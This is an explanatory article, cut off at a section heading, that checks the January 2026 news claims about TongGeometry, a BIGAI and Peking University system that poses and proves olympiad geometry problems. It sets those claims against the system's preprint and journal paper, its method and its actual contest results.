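# TongGeometry in the news: claims of a general-AI breakthrough and a win over US rivals, checked against the system

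## The system, its makers and the January 2026 announcement

TongGeometry is a computer system that poses and proves plane geometry problems at the level of school mathematics olympiads. Researchers at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) and Peking University built it, and the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their paper on 26 January 2026. Within two days, Chinese state media had presented the system as a general artificial intelligence, a world first, independently developed in China and better than AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's program for the same kind of problem. Other newspapers reported it as a Chinese win over American competitors, and all of these claims rest on that one paper.

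### Olympiad geometry and auxiliary constructions

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly world contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. The geometry problems ask for a proof, for example that three points lie on one line or that two angles are equal. The theorems needed are mostly ones about triangles and circles that any keen student knows, but they often can't be applied to the figure as given. The solver first has to add a point, line or circle that the problem does not mention, which mathematicians call an auxiliary construction.

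To prove that two equal rafters of a gable roof meet a level beam at the same angle, one can draw a post from the ridge to the middle of the beam. The post is an auxiliary construction because it isn't part of the original question. It splits the gable into two triangles whose sides match, pair by pair, so the triangles are mirror images and the angles are equal.

The extra point that a proof needs is harder to spot in IMO problems. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024), the preprint that introduced TongGeometry, includes the system's proofs for Problem 4 of the 2024 contest. That problem starts from a triangle ABC and the centre I of the circle that touches its three sides, adds five further points, and asks for a proof that two angles sum to 180 degrees. One of the proofs first extends the segment AI beyond I by its own length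 to a new point Z, which makes I the midpoint of AZ. Because the problem already includes the midpoints of AB and AC, this creates pairs of similar triangles, and the angles at I reappear at Z. Theorems about circles then complete the proof. The official solution uses the same extra point.

Computers have long been able to do the deductive part of a geometry proof. A deductive database, a program that applies fixed geometry rules to known facts until no new fact follows, can work out angles faster than any student. But if the proof needs a point that is not in the diagram, the program stops without a proof. It cannot try every possible new point, because a point can go almost anywhere and each choice opens more choices. There are also few past olympiad problems from which a machine could learn where useful points tend to lie.

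Researchers still disagree about how serious this difficulty is. *Achieving Olympia-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, attributes the continued lead of specialised geometry programs over general language models to the language models' weak heuristics for auxiliary constructions. But Duan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, found that adding points at random was enough to reach the level of a human silver medallist. A good rule engine with plenty of guesses can apparently solve many of these problems, so a high score in olympiad geometry is weaker evidence of insight than the contest's reputation suggests.

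### AlphaGeometry and the score of 25

AlphaGeometry made olympiad geometry famous as a test for AI. Trinh, Wu and He (2024) described the system in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, published in *Nature* in January 2024. It has two parts, a rule engine and a language model (a neural network that continues text, here in a formal geometry language). The engine deduces everything it can from the figure. If the goal is not among the results, the language model suggests one auxiliary construction, and the engine runs again on the enlarged figure. This repeats until the system finds a proof or runs out of time. Researchers call such a pairing neuro-symbolic. Because the rules check the neural network's guesses, a bad guess wastes time but cannot produce a false proof. The developers trained the language model without human proofs, using millions of computer-generated theorems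 and proofs.

They tested AlphaGeometry on 30 geometry problems from the IMOs of 2000 to 2022, a set now known as IMO-AG-30. It solved 25, while the rule engine alone solved 14 and the best earlier method, which turns geometry into algebraic equations, solved 10. Human gold medallists average 25.9 on the same scale.

That last figure is why 25 became the score to beat. The test set was public and small, and it came with human averages, so a later system that solved one more problem would beat both the machine record and the average gold medallist.

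### BIGAI and Peking University

BIGAI opened in September 2020, according to *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It is a non-profit institute that collaborates with Peking and Tsinghua universities. The Beijing city government and China's Ministry of Science and Technology support it, according to Peking University's *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* (2023). CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes BIGAI as the only Chinese laboratory whose openly stated sole mission is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that equals or exceeds human ability on most mental tasks.

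BIGAI's founder and director is Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision specialist who spent many years at the University of California, Los Angeles. He moved to Peking University in 2020 to lead its Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and the South China Morning Post reported at the time that the university was already working with the city and the central government on a separate new institute. Under Zhu, BIGAI has avoided the very large language models of OpenAI and Google and drawn instead on cognitive science and brain research. Its slogan for this approach, "small data, big task", reappeared in the TongGeometry coverage.

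CSET analysts found that Zhu had told high-level state bodies that his project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. The Guardian suggested in the headline text of *'I have to do it'* (2025), a profile of Zhu, that he might hold the key to who wins the global AI race. Zhu and the foreign press were therefore already presenting his work as part of a national competition before anyone reported on TongGeometry.

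A reporter who wrote "general" next to "TongGeometry" was partly translating the name. *Tong* (通) means "general" in Chinese, and BIGAI uses the syllable in the names of its projects. The best known is Tong Tong, a simulated child who lives in a virtual home. South China Morning Post's *World's first AI child unveiled in Beijing by award-winning Chinese scientist* compared its abilities to those of a three- or four-year-old. Zhu called it the first real AGI agent in an interview with the state broadcaster CGTN, which Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* transcribed. TongGeometry's Chinese name, 通矩模型, combines the same syllable with the word for a carpenter's square.

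The announcement credited five institutions: BIGAI, two schools of Peking University (psychological and cognitive sciences, and intelligence science and technology), the university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its AI institute in Wuhan. Zhu holds senior posts at three of the five. He directs BIGAI. He is also dean of the Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to BIGAI's *AI gets a mind of its own*, and chief scientist at the Wuhan institute, according to Hannas and his co-authors. Four of the preprint's eight authors, including Zhu, list both BIGAI and the university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence as affiliations, three list only BIGAI, and one lists only the university.

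Yixin Zhu is an assistant professor in the school of psychological and cognitive sciences. The quotations in the Chinese reports came from him and the first author, Chi Zhang of BIGAI. According to the preprint's list of contributions, Zhang curated the data, ran the investigation, wrote the first draft and shared the programming with one colleague. BIGAI, a National Science and Technology Major Project and the National Natural Science Foundation funded the work.

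### What TongGeometry is

TongGeometry generates and solves olympiad geometry problems. Using statistics from 196 past olympiad problems, it generated 6.7 billion new ones, each with a proof that needs an auxiliary construction. The team submitted ten of these to two contests in 2024, and the organisers selected three. One appeared in the Beijing round of China's National High School Mathematics League, and two reached the shortlist of the US Ersatz Math Olympiad, a volunteer-run contest separate from the official American one. TongGeometry is a neuro-symbolic system of the same broad type as AlphaGeometry, and it proved all 30 problems in IMO-AG-30. It handles only plane geometry, not the algebra, number theory and combinatorics that make up the rest of an IMO paper, and someone must first translate each problem into its formal language.

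### Thirteen months from preprint to news

Zhang and his co-authors posted their preprint on 14 December 2024, before journal review. It already reported the 6.7 billion problems, the three contest selections, the score of 30 out of 30, and the solving time of at most 38 minutes on a machine with one consumer graphics card. They also compared TongGeometry to a coach and earlier systems to students in that version.

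*Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version, came out on 26 January 2026 and appeared on the cover of the journal's January issue. *Science and Technology Daily* covered it on 26 and 27 January in two articles by Yang Xue, the longer *我国在通用人工智能逻辑推理领域实现重大跨越* ("China makes a major leap in logical reasoning for general AI"; Yang, 2026) and the shorter *全球首个!国产AI出的题被收入高规格人类数学竞赛* ("World first! Problems by a Chinese AI enter top-level human maths contests"; Yang, 2026). Xinhua's English report (2026) is datelined 27 January, and China Daily posted a copy the next day. Holly Chik's story for the South China Morning Post was out by 29 January, the date on Peking University's copy, *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry* (2026). The Star (2026), a Malaysian paper, ran it a day later under the same title.

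The main results were therefore thirteen months old when they became news. Such a delay is normal, since peer review is slow and the press usually reports research when a journal publishes it, but it matters a good deal for any claim to be ahead. In February 2025, less than two months after the preprint, Google DeepMind described AlphaGeometry 2, which solved 84% of the IMO geometry problems of the previous 25 years. That July, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42 points, a gold-medal score, on the full IMO paper, not only its geometry problems. Yet the news reports of January 2026 compared TongGeometry with the AlphaGeometry of January 2024. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to earn a perfect IMO score, Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

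The journal version came out thirteen months after the preprint and adds Problem 2 of the 2025 IMO. Students first saw this geometry problem seven months after the preprint appeared, so no published solution existed when the team obtained its original results. The journal version also adds a weekly contest for students. Educational use was only a hope in the preprint, but the new abstract mentions the "deployment of a preliminary system".

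The journal article is also worded more cautiously than the preprint, in contrast to the press coverage. The preprint's abstract described TongGeometry as "outperforming gold medalists for the first time" and said it had produced the most extensive repository of geometry theorems to date. The journal's abstract says it outperforms average top human competitors "on this specific dataset" and that its repository is larger than those of existing systems. The body of the journal article still calls TongGeometry the first method to surpass gold medallists on the benchmark, but it adds a disclaimer that is not in the preprint: "we do not claim TongGeometry surpasses an average IMO gold medallist in geometry generally". Chik quoted the disclaimer in the South China Morning Post. The Xinhua report and both versions of Yang's article omitted it, although they appeared on or after the day the journal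 article was published.

### Who runs the outlets

Xinhua is China's official state news agency and an institution of the State Council, the country's cabinet. Other media often reprint its reports unchanged, so a single report can look like many. *Science and Technology Daily* is the newspaper of the Ministry of Science and Technology, which also supports BIGAI. A report there on a BIGAI system is therefore closer to an in-house announcement than to outside scrutiny. Yang's long version fits that description because it quotes only two people, both of whom are among the paper's authors.

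The sites that carried the copies also have ties to the Communist Party. China Daily answers to the party's propaganda department, and Huanqiu, which reposted both of Yang's articles, is the website of the *Global Times*, a tabloid under the party's main newspaper, the *People's Daily*. The South China Morning Post, by contrast, is a commercial Hong Kong newspaper that the Chinese technology company Alibaba bought in 2016. Its story attributed the claim of superiority to the system's developers in the first sentence.

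## How the coverage was worded and how it spread

Three texts supplied most of the wording in the coverage: Yang's long article in *Science and Technology Daily*, Xinhua's English report, and Holly Chik's story for the South China Morning Post, which The Star reprinted. Smaller websites then rewrote them. *Chinese Researchers Unveil TongGeometry*, on an AI news site, follows Xinhua closely. *Chinese AI system sets new benchmark in Olympiad-level geometry solving* (2026), from the Indian technology outlet The Mainstream, follows Chik. AcademicJobs, a site that lists university vacancies, ran two articles. *TongGeometry Revolutionizes AI Math Reasoning* combines Yang's main claim with a quotation from Xinhua, and *Chinese AI Geometry Olympiad Breakthrough* mixes Xinhua's quotations with Chik's emphasis on American competition.

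No single text makes all five claims in the table below. Only the state outlets call the system independently developed, and their reporters never describe its rivals as American.

| Text | World's first | General AI or AGI | Independently developed | Better than DeepMind's system | Better than US rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, journal abstract | No | No, "neuro-symbolic system" | No | "Surpasses the existing state of the art", no rival named | No |
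| Yang, long article | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, "comprehensively" | No |
| Yang, short article | Yes, and in the headline | Yes | Yes | Yes, "comprehensively" | No |
| Xinhua, English report | Only in a quotation from Chi Zhang | "General artificial intelligence (AGI) system" | Yes | "Fully outperformed" | No |
| The Star, Chik's story | Only for beating gold medallists on the benchmark, quoting the paper | No | No | Yes, according to the developers | "US competitors" |
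| *Chinese Researchers Unveil TongGeometry* | No | "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) system" | No | "Reportedly outperforms" | No |
| AcademicJobs, article on reasoning | Yes | "General AI system" | No | Yes | No, "global competitors" |
| AcademicJobs, article on the olympiad | Only for the contest problems | Only as a step towards it | No | Yes | "US rivals" |
| The Mainstream | No | No | No | DeepMind not named | "Leading American models" |

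### "World's first" and "general AI"

In the journal abstract, Zhang and colleagues describe TongGeometry as "becoming an artificial intelligence system to achieve this dual capability", meaning both discovering and solving problems. The phrase is oddly flat, and an editor may well have cut "the first" from it. Both of Yang's articles include "first" and add "general" in their opening sentence, which calls TongGeometry 全球首个 ("the world's first") 通用人工智能系统 ("general AI system") that can both pose and solve problems.

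In the Chinese sentence, the words about posing and solving come between "the world's first" and "general AI system". Read strictly, Yang's claim is only that no earlier general AI system had both abilities. A hurried reader can easily take it to mean that TongGeometry is the first general AI system of any kind. Even in the strict sense, Yang assumes that TongGeometry is general AI.

BIGAI was already in the habit of pairing "world's first" with "general". In 2025 it put 全球首个通用智能体 ("world's first general agent") in the headline of *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*, a post about an earlier project. A biography of Song-Chun Zhu on the World Robot Conference's website gives a similar title to Tong Tong, the simulated child, and adds that the Beijing city government mentioned the project in its 2024 work report. Yang may simply have used the institute's usual wording.

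Other Chinese developers use the formula too. On 27 January, the date of Xinhua's report, China Daily's *AI model focused on optics developed* (2026) introduced Optics GPT, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, as the world's first large language model built specifically for optics. One example cannot show how common the habit is, but it does show that a developer can easily be first in a narrow enough category. The same article contrasts Optics GPT with "general artificial intelligence tools", meaning software trained on broad, mixed data. Chinese state media therefore used nearly the same English phrase on the same day for everyday AI tools and for a geometry prover.

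The claim grew as it was translated into English. 通用人工智能 is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but Yang wrote it without the abbreviation in the opening sentence and added "AGI" only in a later passage about the field's future. Xinhua put the abbreviation in its first sentence. *Chinese Researchers Unveil TongGeometry* then put the English words in their customary order, "Artificial General Intelligence". A dictionary would support each change, but English readers end up being told that a Chinese team has announced AGI.

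Yang's long article contains two more claims of a first. It quotes Chi Zhang calling the system the first internationally to move from imitating solutions to creating problems, and it states that AI-made problems had never before entered a high-level human contest. The "world first!" in the short article's headline refers to those contest problems. The short article also drops the quotation marks around Zhang's remark, so a developer's opinion of his own work reads like the newspaper's finding. Xinhua was more careful here than *Science and Technology Daily*, because it attributes its only "global first" to Zhang.

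### Two state reports, probably one source

Xinhua's English report follows Yang's long article almost passage by passage. Both begin their background by describing the olympiad as a test of machine reasoning (a "litmus test" in English, a touchstone in Chinese) and recalling AlphaGeometry's fame in early 2024. They then call AlphaGeometry a "passive solver" and TongGeometry an "honour student" and a "master teacher". Next they quote Zhang, then cover the single graphics card, the compressed search space, Yixin Zhu's remarks and the three contest problems. Both end with the hope that BIGAI's "Tong" series will help Chinese AI take the lead in more fields.

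The teacher comparison comes from the preprint's contrast between a coach and students. The state reports describe TongGeometry as both the student with full marks and the teacher, and they change the coach to a 名师 (renowned teacher).

Yang writes near the end that the team developed key technology itself and comprehensively surpassed the top international level, represented by DeepMind. Xinhua moved both claims into its first two sentences, which is the main difference in order. News agencies normally lead with the strongest claim, so the change is routine, but anyone who read only those sentences would have learned that TongGeometry beat DeepMind's system without learning at what task.

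The English is also less clear. Yang's "top international level" became "international benchmarks, including DeepMind's AlphaGeometry", although a benchmark in AI research is normally a set of test problems and AlphaGeometry is a competing program. Xinhua was more specific than Yang in one respect, because it named a particular program where he had named a whole company. It replaced Yang's opening reference to "our country's" researchers with "a joint research team", but kept the praise for "original domestic technology".

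Zhu's remarks offer a clue to where the texts came from. Yang quoted only the final sentence, in which Zhu ranks the system with the most advanced AI abroad, and paraphrased the statement that its approach is the key to developing AGI. Xinhua's report quotes Zhu directly on both points. A translator who had only Yang's article would have had to turn the paraphrase into a quotation, but two reporters with the same written statement could easily have treated it differently.

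Unlike Yang, Xinhua hails progress in "the localization of intelligent education", which sounds like a literal translation from Chinese, and mentions future technical support for "Science Large Language Models". A press release from the institutions would explain both the extra lines and the shared ones, but this is an inference, and a joint briefing could have had much the same effect.

Several state media outlets had reported on the research group's work before. Yixin Zhu's personal website links to the *People's Daily*, *Science and Technology Daily*, Xinhua's website and Guangming's website beside a 2024 paper on how machines learn concepts from a few examples. Chi Zhang and Song-Chun Zhu were also among its authors. The links do not show who first drafted any of the reports.

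Whatever the exact route, the two reports should not count as independent confirmation of each other, and neither should copies of them. *China Daily* carried Xinhua's text on a page for the World Internet Conference, without the dateline that identifies the agency. Someone who found the claims in *Science and Technology Daily*, Xinhua and *China Daily* might think that three newsrooms had checked them.

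### Where the American rivals came from

Chik worked from the journal article. Her story quotes it at length and doesn't use Zhang's remarks about beauty or Zhu's about AGI. The story mentions "general AI" only in the institute's name and, like the paper, calls TongGeometry a "neuro-symbolic system".

Chik does, however, mention the rivalry with America in her first sentence, where she reports the developers' claim that TongGeometry had outperformed its "US competitors" in less than half the time and with simpler computing resources. The plural is misleading, since the only competing system in the story is AlphaGeometry, which Chik credits to Google DeepMind and New York University. The Star added a line under the headline about "American competitors", also attributing the claim to the researchers.

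The Mainstream dropped both the attribution and AlphaGeometry's name. Its article opens by stating as fact that a Chinese system has surpassed "leading American models". Readers therefore could not look up which models these were, how old they were or what they had scored. According to the article, the same three problems also went to both the Chinese and the American contest.

AcademicJobs took the theme furthest. It put "TongGeometry Outperforms US Rivals" in a section heading of its olympiad article and wrote in the closing pages that the system "challenges US dominance". Neither Chik nor Xinhua had written that. The claim appears on a recruitment page, among advertisements for research posts in China and for advice on academic CVs.

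The state outlets also told a national story, but in different terms from Chik's. Their reporters compared domestic technology with an "international" level and looked forward to Chinese leadership. For a Chinese reader, the important point was perhaps self-reliance. Chik presented the story as a race between two countries, and the writers who later reworked her article kept that framing but dropped her qualifier, "according to its developers".

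### How the rewrites changed the evidence

Some of the changes went beyond emphasis. Yang and Xinhua both put "passive solver" in quotation marks without saying who had used the phrase. *Chinese Researchers Unveil TongGeometry* reported that "researchers" had described AlphaGeometry this way. It also listed "Passive Solver" and "Master Teacher" in a comparison table, in the same columns as the hardware requirements, which makes a promotional contrast look like a technical specification.

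Similarly, AcademicJobs presented the opinions of two of the system's developers as outside approval. Zhang had called the work a paradigm shift, and the AcademicJobs article on reasoning says that unnamed "experts" hail it as one. The same article attributes a version of Zhu's "small data, big task" remark to unnamed "stakeholders", with the added claim that this approach is vital for sustainable AI.

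That article also gave different numbers. It said TongGeometry solved all 25 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024 in an average of 1.5 seconds, while AlphaGeometry needed 32 H100s, which are powerful Nvidia chips. Chik, who took her figures from the paper, reported that TongGeometry solved 30 problems in up to 38 minutes and that AlphaGeometry used four older V100 cards. AcademicJobs' own olympiad article gives the same figures as Chik, so the site contradicts itself. Nothing in the abstract, the state reports or Chik's story supports the more spectacular figures.

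### What the reports left out

Yang and Xinhua both said TongGeometry had surpassed DeepMind, but neither gave a score for TongGeometry or DeepMind's AlphaGeometry. Yang said TongGeometry could solve every problem from a period of about 25 years, and Xinhua said every problem since 2000. Neither mentioned that the test set had 30 problems or how narrowly AlphaGeometry had missed solving them all. Chik gave both scores and the gold medallists' average.

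The state reports also omit that TongGeometry generated 6.7 billion problems. The figure is impressive, but it would have seemed inconsistent with their complaint that AlphaGeometry relied on large datasets of synthetic, or computer-generated, training examples. Chik included the figure when she described how the system poses problems.

None of the three main texts mentions the preprint or AlphaGeometry 2, Google's newer system. Scientific American had covered that system eleven months earlier in *Google’s AI Can Beat the Smartest High Schoolers in Math*, so a reporter who compared TongGeometry with "the top international level" had good reason to ask about it.

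None of the reporters quoted an outside mathematician or AI researcher. Xinhua and Yang quoted only Zhang and Zhu, and Chik quoted only the paper. Chik's story is better documented and attributes its claims more carefully, but it also contains no independent judgement of the system.

She did keep the authors' disclaimer about gold medallists, which the state reports omitted. Peking University, one of the system's home institutions, republished her story in full under her name on its English news site, so it was willing to show foreign readers the disclaimer. If the state reports were based on a press release, either the release lacked the disclaimer or the reporters cut it.

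## Posing problems: what "autonomous creation" covers

Chi Zhang described TongGeometry as a shift from "imitative solving" to "autonomous creation", in Xinhua's translation. "Autonomous creation" refers to a search program that draws geometric figures, derives facts about them and keeps the facts whose proofs need an auxiliary construction. Once started, the program does this without human help, but statistics from past olympiad problems guide the search, and people chose which results to send to contests.

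### From an empty canvas to a problem

TongGeometry starts with an empty canvas, draws a first figure, such as a triangle, and then adds one construction at a time, perhaps a midpoint or a circle through three points. After each addition, a rule engine derives every fact it can about the enlarged figure and records what each fact follows from, so one can trace any fact back to the drawing steps behind it. In the preprint by Zhang and colleagues, every line of each proof lists the reasons for it after the word "because", with the numbers of the earlier lines it relies on.

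The program then compares two sets of drawing steps for each fact. The construction sequence, C, contains the fewest steps needed to state the fact, and the proof sequence, P, contains the steps its proof uses. If the two are the same, a student could prove the fact from the figure as given. If C is a proper subset of P (C ⊊ P), the proof needs every step in C and at least one more, and the program keeps the fact as a problem. The extra steps, P \ C, are called auxiliary constructions. For the gable roof, P \ C is the post.

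Each stored problem has three parts: the figure that the student sees, the fact to prove and the auxiliary constructions that the student doesn't see. Posing a problem this way is much easier than solving it, because a solver has to guess which point is missing, while the generator has already drawn it and makes the problem by leaving it out of the statement. Every problem also comes with a proof, because the program only keeps facts that the rule engine has derived.

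### A worked example

The journal article illustrates the method with a triangle ABC. D is the midpoint of BC, and E is the incentre, the centre of the circle that touches all three sides. Perpendiculars from E meet BC, AC and AB at F, G and H. The lines EF and GH cross at I. The program finds that A, I and D lie on one line, a fact that many olympiad students learn as a standard lemma.

One way to prove it is to draw a line through I parallel to BC, which meets AB at J and AC at K.

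1. EI is perpendicular to BC, so it is also perpendicular to JK. The angles EIJ and EHJ are then both right angles, which puts E, I, H and J on one circle. For the same reason, E, I, G and K lie on another.
2. Angles that stand on the same arc of a circle are equal. So angle EJI equals angle EHG, and angle EKI equals angle EGH.
3. EH and EG are both radii of the circle inside the triangle, so angles EHG and EGH are equal. Triangle EJK therefore has two equal angles, and its height EI meets JK at the midpoint.
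4. JK is parallel to BC, so the line from A through the midpoint of JK also passes through the midpoint of BC. That line contains A, I and D.

The points J and K do not appear in the statement. The construction sequence ends with I, while the proof sequence also contains the parallel line and its two intersections, so the fact passes the program's test.

The journal article gives the discovered fact as AI = DI, which would normally mean that I is equally far from A and D. This is false in general. In the triangle with B = (0, 0), C = (15, 0) and A = (6.6, 11.2), whose sides are 13, 14 and 15, D is (7.5, 0), E is (7, 4) and I is about (7, 6.22). I lies on the line AD, but AI is about 4.99 and DI about 6.24. The error doesn't affect the method and is probably one of notation. TongGeometry's proofs express collinearity by equating two lines, and "line AI is the same as line DI" is easily shortened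 to "AI = DI".

### Steering the search

A program that adds constructions blindly wastes much of its time redrawing the same figures. In the example, one can draw D at any stage, and F, G and H in any order once E is in place, so 36 different orders produce the same nine points. TongGeometry avoids this duplication with a canonical ordering, a rule that gives each figure one standard sequence of steps.

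This is presumably the "normalized representation technology" that Xinhua, in the copy posted by China Daily, credited with shrinking the search space by several orders of magnitude and solving the problem of path explosion. A standard order does shrink the search space by removing repeats, and the saving grows quickly with the number of steps that don't depend on each other. But it doesn't solve path explosion, because the number of different figures still multiplies with every step. The program also needs a way to select which figures to explore.

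The program uses symmetry as one guide when building a figure. It keeps a symmetry map, a record of which objects are counterparts, and uses it to preserve symmetry as the figure grows. If B and C trade places in the worked example, G and H do too, while the other points keep their roles and the fact stays the same. Contest organisers like symmetric problems, and about 61% of TongGeometry's output has some form of symmetry.

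The program also keeps promising half-finished figures in a replay buffer, so the search can restart from one of them instead of from an empty canvas. When Zhang and colleagues looked through the buffer, they recognised figures that olympiad coaches already know well. One is built around the mixtilinear incircle, a circle that touches two sides of a triangle and, from inside, the circle through its three corners. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, had once called this the "richest configuration".

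It is encouraging that the search arrived at a figure that experts admire, but it did not start from a neutral position. The statistics from 196 human-made olympiad problems serve as a prior, meaning a built-in preference for some choices over others. The search therefore leans towards the kinds of construction that people have found fruitful before. (The authors also write that they selected the 225 problems of their own test set from this pool of 196. One of the numbers must count something different, perhaps several formal statements from the same contest question.)

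In the journal article, the authors concede that a human prior may confine the search. A program that follows the habits of past problem-setters is more likely to produce problems a contest would accept, and less likely to find a new kind of problem. The search produces new problems, but the standards that guide it come partly from people. Yixin Zhu made a similar point to Xinhua when he credited the system's success to "simulating the intuition and aesthetics of human mathematicians".

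### The "aesthetic value" of a problem

Explaining the system's standard for beauty, Zhang told Xinhua that a proposition has "aesthetic value" as an olympiad problem when it is far harder to prove than to construct. Many mathematicians would recognise this idea, because a good contest problem has a short statement and a surprising proof.

The generator's rule is a much weaker version of this. It requires the proof to use at least one drawing step that the statement lacks, but the proof need not be far harder, and the extra step need not be difficult to find. A problem that no olympiad would set, such as the gable roof, can therefore satisfy it.

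The size of the output also shows that the rule filters out little. The 6.7 billion problems come from about 71 million distinct combinations of a figure and its auxiliary constructions, an average of about 95 problems per combination. Problems from the same combination differ only in the fact to prove, so an olympiad committee would probably regard many of them as variants of one another.

Zhang also told Xinhua that TongGeometry can "precisely capture" high-quality problems from a vast pool. The preprint, however, describes picking suitable problems out of billions as an unresolved challenge, because no automatic method of assessing them existed. The researchers drew up scoring rubrics for difficulty and suitability, inspired by GeoGen, an earlier problem generator by Patrik Bak. Bak advised them on the rubrics and on how to generate good proposals. They then asked people to look at the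 results.

### Choosing ten proposals

During the initial phase of the search, the team enlisted a 2023 IMO gold medallist and a student member of the Chinese national team, who examined a batch of problems by hand before the contests' 2024 deadlines. The ten proposals therefore came from an early batch, not the full 6.7 billion, although The Star's *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry at a top US maths Olympiad* (2026) described the selection as coming after the whole collection was generated.

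At least one of the ten proposals wasn't new. The first one for the Beijing contest takes an acute triangle ABC whose altitudes meet at the orthocentre H, and asks for a proof that the centre of the circle through the feet of the altitudes is the midpoint between A and the centre of the circle through B, C and H. Elsewhere in the preprint, Zhang and colleagues describe this fact as a lemma known in the olympiad community and cite it as evidence that their search can rediscover such results.

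The lemma, which the organisers in Beijing did not choose, has a very short proof with vectors. If positions are measured from the centre of the circle through A, B and C, the orthocentre is A + B + C, and the centre of the circle through the feet is half of that. The centre of the circle through B, C and the orthocentre is B + C, so the midpoint between it and A is also (A + B + C)/2. TongGeometry reasons in classical style and lacks this shortcut, so a fact that counts as demanding for the program can be quick for a student who knows another technique.

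Other proposals were harder, at least for a machine, as AlphaGeometry solved three of the ten. This is reasonable evidence that the problems are not trivial, but it doesn't show which system is better, because TongGeometry had a proof of each problem before anyone selected it.

People also seem to have shaped the wording. In the fifth proposal to the US contest, solvers have to find the condition two lines must satisfy for four points to lie on a circle. According to the paper, the generator produces complete facts about finished figures, so someone presumably removed the condition from one of these facts to turn it into an open question.

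### One problem in Beijing

The team sent four proposals to the Beijing round of the 2024 National High School Mathematics League, and the organisers used one. It was the second of four problems on the paper and the only geometry problem, worth 40 of the 180 points.

The contest version is mathematically identical to the proposal, although the organisers exchanged the roles of A and C and renamed most of the other points. Students start with the altitudes of an acute triangle, draw a parallel line, a circle and a second parallel line, and prove that two points are equally far from the circle's centre. This is the best evidence that TongGeometry can set problems, because a real contest used its problem without changing the geometry.

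The level of the contest is less clear from the coverage. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a qualifying competition for the national team and write that their problem appeared "in the final competition". The exam paper they reproduce is headed 北京赛区预赛, "Beijing region, preliminary round". By "final" they probably meant the exam as the organisers finally set it, but a reader could easily take it to mean the last and hardest stage.

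### Two shortlisted problems in the United States

The other six proposals went to the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO). In his short article, Yang called it 美国精英奥赛, the "American elite olympiad", but "ersatz" means "substitute". According to the contest's web page, *US Ersatz Math Olympiad*, any middle or high school student in the US may enter, and the contest runs largely on an honour system. Its organisers do aim for the difficulty of the IMO, so a problem has to be hard to be accepted.

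Evan Chen directs the contest, and the preprint includes his reply to the team. He wrote that he had edited the statements of proposals 4, 5 and 6 "a lot" and would probably try 4 and 5 on the shortlist to see how they did. He warned that the shortlist was already about half geometry, most of it hard, but added that "you might get lucky". He left out proposal 6 because he had plenty of geometry at that level and didn't want to overwhelm his reviewers. The team got the remaining four proposals back.

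A USEMO shortlist comes nearer the beginning of the selection process than the end. Chen, who blogs as vEnhance, described the process in *USEMO Problem Development, Behind the Scenes* (vEnhance, 2020). The contest takes proposals "from basically anyone". The director edits them and assembles a packet, ideally of about 20 problems and at most about 30. If one person sends in many problems, the director may take only the few he likes best. Volunteers then spend weeks trying the problems and rating their difficulty and quality before the director chooses six for the exam.

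If the 2024 packet was the usual size, a problem on the shortlist had roughly a one in four chance of being selected. The chance was probably lower for geometry problems, because Chen already had so many. A shortlist also includes work by many people. *The 7th US Ersatz Math Olympiad* (Chen, 2025) lists about 20 authors with at least one problem on the following year's shortlist.

Neither of TongGeometry's two shortlisted problems reached the exam. The official paper, USEMO (2024), contains two geometry problems. Problem 3 concerns two points on the circle around a triangle and asks for a proof that two angles are equal. Problem 5 is about a pair of tangent circles. Both differ from TongGeometry's proposals, one of which asks for a proof that two segments are equally long, while the other is the question about four points on a circle. MathDB's *2024 USEMO*, an unofficial listing, credits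 each of the six exam problems to a named person, and none of those people is an author of the TongGeometry paper.

This outcome is weak evidence of the problems' quality. In its guidelines for problem authors, USEMO (2025) says that it is nearly always short of easy problems and of algebra and number theory, and that problems with short solutions are easier to grade and more likely to succeed. The contest therefore needs hard geometry problems least. Still, Chen's shortlisting of two problems shows only that an experienced coach found them worth his reviewers' time after he had rewritten them.

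The contest's sponsor in 2024 was the CoRe Lab of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and five of the preprint's eight authors list that institute as an affiliation. The authors thanked Chen for help with evaluating problems and declared no competing interests. Nothing suggests that the sponsorship helped the proposals. But Yang wrote that contest circles had recognised the system's originality, and readers might have liked to know that one of the two contests had a sponsor at one of the system's home institutions.

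### How one problem became three

The body of the preprint reports these results accurately, but the abstract counts three proposals as "selected in real competitions". The USEMO took place on 26 and 27 October 2024, seven weeks before the preprint appeared, so anyone could already check that neither shortlisted problem was on the exam. The journal abstract of January 2026 still describes three proposals as "selected" by contests.

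Yang then wrote that the three problems had been 正式入选, "officially selected", for the Beijing contest and the USEMO. Xinhua dropped the American contest and reported that all three had been officially selected in Beijing, three times the actual number. Xinhua probably introduced the error by accident when shortening Yang's sentence, which mentions both contests but doesn't say how many problems went to each. The Star gave the correct figures for both contests, which a reporter could find by reading past the abstract.

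Coaches also edit TongGeometry's problems for the weekly student contest that the journal article describes. As at the USEMO, the program generates the problems and an experienced person makes them suitable for students, so "autonomous" describes only the generation. This is a sensible way to use the system and could save coaches a good deal of time.

### The first system to both pose and solve?

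Apart from the words "general AI", Yang's claim to a world first depends on what counts as posing a problem, and two earlier systems come close to doing that.

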